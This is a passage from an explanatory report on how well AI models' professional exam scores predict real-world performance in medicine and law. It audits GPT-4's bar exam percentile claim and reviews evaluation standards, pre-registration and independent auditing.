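A correct exam answer raised a model's accuracy on the matching patients by only 1 to 14 points. If exam questions predicted practice perfectly, the last column would be close to 100%. Across these seven models, the correlation between exam scores and results on patient records is about −0.06, or practically none, though Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. Leaving out GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the patient notes, raises the correlation only to about 0.18.

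These figures come from what Alaa and colleagues call a proof of concept. The matching is crude because two patients may take the same drug for different reasons, so a matched record may require different knowledge from the exam question. GPT-4's 71% is also well below the 81% to 86% that other researchers found on MedQA. The method is more valuable than the numbers, because hospitals could repeat it on current models without sharing patient data.

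The comparison also suggests why the scores differ. Exam questions come with answer options and include only the details needed to answer them. Real notes contained far more medical concepts, many irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also had proportionally more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment than the hospital's notes.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The strongest evidence about use by ordinary people is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026), a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible.

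The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a user | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
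|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group gave the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's would have.

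Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

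Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the usual 60% pass mark. But a model's exam score for a scenario was largely unrelated to how well its users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Tests with simulated patients, played by another model, weren't much more predictive, because the simulated patients did better than real people and failed on different scenarios.

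This is consistent with the exam results, because the models clearly had the knowledge, but it shows that a patient may not benefit from it. Even when tested without users, though, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time on average, so naming a condition and judging its urgency are partly separate skills.

The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. A newer model that asked better questions could recover much of the missing information, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results with real users.

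### Doctors and psychiatrists

Trained professionals also gained little from AI help in earlier studies that Bean and colleagues summarize. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In another, doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors, whether or not they had its help.

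Models do less well when they have to run the consultation themselves. *MentalHospital* (2026) compares 12 models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric encounters. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees averaged 27 points higher than Baichuan-M2, the best specialized medical model tested, and the experts averaged 37 points higher than it.

Quality ratings are more mixed. Experts scored higher than the best models for professional interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), but lower for diagnostic rigor (2.54 against 3.14) and expressed empathy (1.22 against 2.16). Oddly, models got higher marks than experts for rigor even though they trailed trainees on objective competence. The Polish examiners similarly found judgments that looked convincing until they read them closely. A good rating may therefore partly reflect how thorough an answer sounds.

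### Law professors prefer the models' answers

The best recent result for AI in law also depends on ratings, but the researchers collected them more carefully. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a working paper from May 2026, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues asked 16 US law professors to write and answer 40 questions that students in a contracts course might ask. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM also answered them, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

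According to the paper's abstract, the professors preferred the AI answer in 75.33% of 2,918 comparisons. The models did about as well as the best professor. The professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to students, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the team matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, which matters because long, well-organized answers often win such comparisons. The sample is smaller than it looks because all the comparisons come from 40 questions and 16 judges. If the professors wrote as quickly as they would answer a student after class, the models beat casual answers rather than the professors' best work.

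The study's findings are consistent with the bar results. Contracts is a bar subject, and the questions cover the same kind of general legal doctrine. The study also weakens the idea that models are good only at multiple-choice questions, because experts judged written explanations.

This result seems to conflict with the Polish exam, where official examiners failed all three models, but the tasks were very different. A short explanation of contract law requires general knowledge and clear writing. The Polish candidates had to decide a particular case under particular statutes, and one model cited statutory articles that don't exist. This fits Martínez's point that general law is not the law of any one place.

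Tutoring is also not client work, and the study did not measure whether students learned more. That omission matters because, in the medical study, good answers from a model did not lead to good decisions by its users. Julian Nyarko, who led the tutoring study, told Stanford Law School that how best to use such tools to improve learning is still an open question.

To support a claim about legal practice, a trial would have to give lawyers realistic client tasks, let a random half of them use a model, and have reviewers mark the work without knowing who had used the model. Narayanan and Kapoor called for this kind of study of professionals using the tools when they criticized GPT-4's exam results in AI Snake Oil.

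### What each claim requires

The claim that a model can replace a lawyer is much stronger than the claim that it can help one. A lawyer's job includes many tasks that no exam covers, and errors don't average out as they do on a test. A model that answers 93.5% of the bar's 200 multiple-choice questions correctly does extremely well despite getting 13 wrong, but a lawyer who misses 13 of 200 filing deadlines may lose 13 cases.

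| Claim about a model | What it requires | Does the exam evidence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| It answered 76% of these questions correctly | An answer key and a published prompt | Yes, and Martínez repeated the result for GPT-4 |
| It would pass the bar exam | Written answers marked to the official standard, and a total above the pass mark | Very probably for GPT-4, though no bar examiner marked its essays |
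| It did better than most candidates | A named comparison group whose scores are known | Only as an estimate that depends on the group |
| It knows general US law | Similar scores on new and reworded questions | Largely for multiple choice, less so for GPT-4's essays |
| It has the other skills of a person with this score | Tests of those skills on the model itself | No |
| It gives good answers to legal questions | Blind expert review of answers to realistic questions | Only in part, but Salinas and colleagues supply it for tutoring in contract law |
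| It helps people make better decisions | A randomized comparison of people with and without the model | No, and Bean and colleagues found no such benefit for the public in medicine |
| It can replace a lawyer | Reliable work across the whole job, including clients, facts and negotiation | No |

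## How should a capability announcement be audited?

OpenAI's bar exam announcement combined a score, a pass, a rank and, by implication, a level of professional skill. An auditor has to separate these claims and check each one against its own evidence. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Fix the exact claim, with its wording, date and place of publication.
2. Identify the model version, the form of the exam and the date of each.
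3. Recompute the score from the model's released answers.
4. Trace the comparison group to a published table of scores.
5. Have trained graders mark the written answers, mixed in with human candidates' scripts, without knowing which are which.
6. Test for contamination by more than one method, since every method misses something.
7. Obtain every prompt and every run, including those the team discarded.
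8. State how uncertain the score and the rank are.
9. Disclose who ran the test, who paid for it and who stood to gain.
10. Have an outside team repeat the test.
11. Publish corrections wherever the claim appeared.

An outside auditor can do several of these steps with documents and arithmetic, but usually needs help from the research team or the developer with the blind marking, the contamination search and the discarded runs.

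### The GPT-4 bar claim, item by item

| Audit item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Partly met | OpenAI gave a score and a rank, but no comparison group |
| Model, exam form and date | Partly met | The exam is clear, but the model is an undated pre-release version |
| Score recomputed from released answers | Met | The published marks reproduce the total to within about a point |
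| Comparison group traced | Unmet | OpenAI cited no source for the percentile |
| Blind marking by trained graders | Unmet | Two of the researchers marked the essays |
| Contamination tested by several methods | Partly met | OpenAI ran one text search |
| Every prompt and run | Partly met | Well documented for multiple choice, less so for the essays |
| Uncertainty stated | Unmet | OpenAI gave no margin of error for the score or the rank |
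| Interests disclosed | Partly met | The Casetext affiliation is public, but its significance is easy to miss |
| Independent replication | Partly met | Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half only |
| Corrections published | Unmet | OpenAI's report still had the old percentile a year later |

Katz and colleagues did more than most teams. They logged every response, posted the outputs and code online, averaged their multiple-choice runs and asked OpenAI to check the questions for contamination. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule examined.

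In the abstract of its technical report, OpenAI puts GPT-4's bar exam score "around the top 10% of test takers", but in the introduction it writes that the score "falls in the top 10%". Even on the favorable February chart, 298 points is at about the 89th percentile, so "in" slightly overstates the result, though "around" is accurate. Forbes went further with a headline, cited by Martínez, that GPT-4 "beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar".

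Reuel and colleagues suggest attaching a full path to every score, from the family of tests down to the scoring rule. For the bar claim, the path could list the Uniform Bar Exam, the practice multiple-choice exam and July 2022 written questions, and finally a percentile among February 2019 candidates in Illinois. LLM Stats listed the percentile as an exam score of 90.0%, a mistake that a website would be less likely to make if it copied the whole path.

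The model's identity is harder to establish. Katz and colleagues used an "alpha", or early test, version of GPT-4, which their main text does not date. For the exams it ran itself, OpenAI reports using a version from March 1, 2023 for most multiple-choice questions and an earlier, unfinished one from February 23 for written answers. Martínez later got almost the same multiple-choice score, so the version probably made little difference to that half of the exam.

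The older model's name, "GPT-3.5", also refers to different models in the two documents. OpenAI gives 213 points as GPT-3.5's score, while Katz and colleagues give it as ChatGPT's. Their "GPT-3.5" is another version, which answered 45.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 49.2%.

GPT-4's score holds up well when recomputed. Its accuracy in the seven multiple-choice subjects ranged from 61.1% in civil procedure to 88.1% in contracts, and the seven figures average 75.6%. The reported total is 75.7%, and the two should nearly match because the subjects have almost equal weight. On the written half, the two practical tasks earned 4.2 and 4.1 out of 6, an average of 4.15:

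4.15 ÷ 6 × 80 = 55.3

Katz and colleagues report 56 points, probably because they rounded the average to 4.2 first. Without that rounding, the total would be about 296 instead of 297, still a passing score. They also describe GPT-4's multiple-choice gain over ChatGPT as 26%, but a rise from 49.2% to 75.7% is 26.5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 54%.

Like the 90th-percentile figure, the subject-level results compare GPT-4 with an unusual group of people. Katz and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. Those averages come from BarNow, NCBE's study platform, so they describe people who were practicing for the exam, some of whom had presumably not finished preparing. GPT-4 scored lower than this group in constitutional law (69.4% against 72%) and torts (64.9% against 71%).

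OpenAI writes under its table of results that it graded the exams by "exam-specific rubrics", but Katz and colleagues report no rubric for the bar essays. For other exams that test writing quality, including the GRE and AP English, OpenAI hired one or two outside graders experienced in marking those essays. The bar exam, which produced the most famous result, therefore had weaker safeguards on its marking than some exams that got far less attention.

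The team's records are also less complete for the essays than for the multiple-choice questions. The paper gives marks only for the format the team chose, which was one sub-question at a time. An auditor would want to see the answers from the rejected formats and have someone mark a sample of them.

### How uncertain was the rank?

Because Katz and colleagues released their data, Martínez could calculate a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 77.1% for their multiple-choice score. Like the interval for his own runs, it applies only to the same 200 questions.

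AI 800-3, a report by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed test from accuracy on similar questions in general. It recommends considering a type of statistical model that can treat the test questions as a sample from a larger pool, and demonstrates it on 22 language models. Martínez used the same type of statistical model to compare prompts.

A simpler formula gives a rough margin for GPT-4's accuracy on similar questions:

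1.96 × √(0.757 × 0.243 ÷ 200) = 0.059, or 5.9 points

A margin of about 12 questions in either direction is roughly 9 scaled points. If the written score stays at 140, GPT-4's total is between about 289 and 307, which is between the 52nd and 71st percentiles of first-time candidates on Martínez's curve. Even the corrected figure, the 62nd percentile, is therefore less precise than it sounds, and this range leaves out any error in the essay marks. Every total in the range is still a pass everywhere, but far below the 90th percentile.

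### Who stood to gain?

OpenAI's acknowledgements list four people who ran the bar exam, and two of them, Pablo Arredondo and Shang Gao, worked at Casetext. Arredondo was its co-founder and chief innovation officer. Ambrogi reported that, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Casetext issued a press release about the exam and confirmed that its legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on the new model. Casetext said the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam".

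Katz and colleagues list Casetext among their affiliations, but readers can't tell from an affiliation that the company was selling a product built on the model under test. A useful disclosure would have included that fact next to the result.

A commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong, but it could more easily have affected the essay scores than the multiple-choice score. Marking multiple-choice answers against a key leaves little room for judgment, and Martínez, who declares no competing interests, got the same score. Grading the essays required judgment on every mark, and Katz and colleagues do not say in their main text which two of them graded the essays. Using outside graders would have removed the question of whether either grader had a stake in the result.

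OpenAI had an even larger interest in the announcement than the exam team did, and gave the percentile its prominence. Katz and colleagues had mentioned it only in a footnote. An audit limited to the exam team's interests would have missed this.

Most test results still come from a single source. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the groups. Such differences can come from prompts and settings as well as from self-interest, but they show why one party's score needs checking. The March 2026 practice bar results, in which ChatGPT 5.2 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, also came from a company testing its own product against competitors.

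### Did OpenAI correct the percentile?

OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies". In May 2023, Martínez published what amounted to an independent audit of one result. A copy of the report from March 2024 still gives the 90th percentile and the top-10% wording, with no comparison group and no note about the dispute.

A short correction, adding "of February 2019 candidates in Illinois", would have made the percentile approximately accurate, though less impressive. Katz and colleagues cite Martínez in their journal article, but most people who saw the claim on OpenAI's website or in the news will never read that article's references. Under this audit, a claim should therefore be corrected in the places where it appeared.

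Martínez argues that an inflated result can do practical harm. Lawyers may rely on a model for work it can't do, and people without lawyers may use it to represent themselves in court. He also sees a risk for AI safety, because inaccurate reports of what models can do may hide real warning signs or create false alarms.

### What rules and standards require

Most current guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invites comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide the institute released on January 30, 2026. The guide covers choosing a test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results, and is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or test AI systems. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), offers research on the reliability of AI agents.

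The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more specific advice in July 2026, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start. If they compare a model with people, the human figures should be statistically robust. They should record each change to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the results. If a model marks the answers, they should check its marks against human marks on a representative sample. Patel and colleagues did not do this for the written part of the CFA exam.

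This advice would have helped with GPT-4's comparison group, but the network leaves out the interpretation of results and assessments that need professional experts. A team could therefore follow its advice on running a test and still publish a misleading headline about lawyers.

The network also points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show internal validity (flaws in the test do not explain the result), external validity (the result holds under real-world conditions) and reproducibility. Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The chapter covers severe, large-scale risks from the most advanced models, so a bar exam score used in marketing would probably fall outside it.

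Medical researchers have their own reporting checklists, such as CONSORT-AI for randomized trials of AI systems and TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models in healthcare. Researchers who follow them describe details such as the model version, the data and how people used the system. The checklists have no legal force of their own, but a journal can require them for publication.

US consumer-protection law applies to companies' claims about what their products can do. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, issued in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

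| Rule or standard | Audit items it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Defining the claim, running the test, reporting results | No |
| The international network's advice | Defining the claim, human comparison, contamination, prompts, checks on model graders | No |
| EU code of practice | Validity and replication, for evaluations of severe risks | Only developers who sign, though the AI Act behind it is law |
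| Medical checklists | Model version, methods and reporting | Only where a journal or funder requires them |
| US consumer-protection law | Evidence for claims made to customers | Yes |

The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned a much bolder claim than OpenAI's. DoNotPay sold its service as a substitute for a lawyer, while OpenAI reported a real score on a simulated exam. A regulator would have to show that leaving out the comparison group misled customers in a way that mattered to them, which would be easier if a company used the percentile to sell legal services. Consumer law also works mostly after the fact, so it can punish an unsupported claim but does little to get the essays marked properly before launch.

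Voluntary checklists have a different weakness, which Reuel and colleagues describe as duplicating work and not being widely adopted. Their alternative collects existing records automatically, but it can only display what evaluators have published. For a typical test, they found 10.7% of the documentation they sought. NIST's draft is too recent to judge its effect from these figures.

### Secret questions, slow audits and controlled access

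Keeping exam questions private prevents leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. Katz and colleagues could not publish the multiple-choice questions from their bar exam test, but anyone could buy them from an authorized seller. Martínez bought them and repeated the test. These sales also made it easier for the questions to reach later models' training data.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues kept their Thai bar questions private until the models and candidates had answered them, then released the questions, the official answers, all 150 essays and 1,164 comments from examiners. Anyone can now check the marking. But models trained after the release may have seen the questions, so testing them requires a new exam.

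NIST is trying a more permanent way to keep test data secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary program in which the institute tests models on data their developers have not seen. It will initially focus on models that interpret images as well as text, so it does not yet help with written professional exams. Outsiders also cannot inspect the questions, so they have to trust the institution that holds them.

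Audits can be slow even when the materials are available. Martínez's preprint appeared 65 days after the GPT-4 announcement. A journal accepted it in January 2024, more than ten months after the announcement, and the original team's article came out in April 2024, after 13 months. An audit on that schedule can correct the record, but many readers will have moved on to a newer model.

Providers can also withdraw a model during a study. Sunkavalli repeatedly gave the same 12 essays to each model grader to check that it still worked and had not changed. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 between his Portuguese and English tests, and all 12 requests then failed. He kept its Portuguese results but could not collect any English ones. Saving every answer, as he did, at least lets others check the marks after a model becomes unavailable.

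The developer's control over access affects some parts of an audit more than others. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company could repeat its contamination search. Katz and colleagues also needed OpenAI's help with a smaller problem. The practical writing tasks were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, and the team could run that test only because OpenAI supplied a version that accepted longer texts.

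Finding the most serious error in the GPT-4 announcement required no special access to the model. Anyone who knew that the percentile came from a February chart could have looked up GPT-4's score of 298 on the July chart, but outsiders didn't know which chart OpenAI had used. A rule requiring developers to name the source of any percentile they publish would therefore have helped more in this case than access to the model, and OpenAI could have complied by adding one sentence.

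### Fresh exams, pre-registration and early access

A newly written exam run by the examining body would solve the most problems at once. The questions could not be in the training data, official graders would mark the answers, and the people taking the same exam would be a clear comparison group. A developer could still try many prompts on older exams and choose the best, but that is legitimate preparation if the final exam is new. The main drawbacks are the cost and, if the exam is as short as the Thai one, the large effect of a single mistake on the score.

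Pre-registration, or fixing the methods and planned comparisons in advance as Sunkavalli did, requires fewer resources and makes it harder to choose a flattering group or prompt afterwards. Sunkavalli predicted that new versions of a model would grade more harshly or leniently without changing how well they agreed with human graders, which would make the change hard to notice. In four of five comparisons the agreement changed too, and he reported that his prediction had failed. He also disclosed that he had amended his plan once, before calculating any of the main results.

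OpenAI used a version of pre-registration while GPT-4 was in training, when it registered predictions of how well the model would do on a set of programming problems. It could have registered a plan for the bar exam too, including which group of test-takers it would use to calculate the percentile. But pre-registration relies on the developer being honest about earlier runs, because a developer could test a model privately, see the result and then register a plan that suits it. Pre-registration also does nothing about poor marking or leaked questions.

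Giving auditors access before release addresses the delay. They could examine the exact version that the developer intends to announce and, with enough access, search its training data themselves. Casetext and its academic partners had early access for the bar exam, which shows that such access is feasible but does not guarantee independence. An independent auditor would need to have no product that depends on the model and to have the right to publish an unfavorable result without the developer's permission.

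These remedies would work best together for a claim about the bar exam. A developer would register its prompts and the claim it wanted to test, then give the finished model to an outside auditor. A state's examiners would add the model's eight written answers to those from a real July sitting. After its graders had marked all the answers, the state could scale the model's marks in the usual way, using the average and spread of only the human candidates' marks, and report the model's rank among those candidates.

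There would still be practical problems. Examiners might recognize a model's style, so the Thai team told the models to write like students. That helped keep the marking blind, but the instruction could also change the quality of an answer. The state would have to run the model where the developer could not record the exam questions. The developer would have to agree in advance to publish the result, whatever it was.
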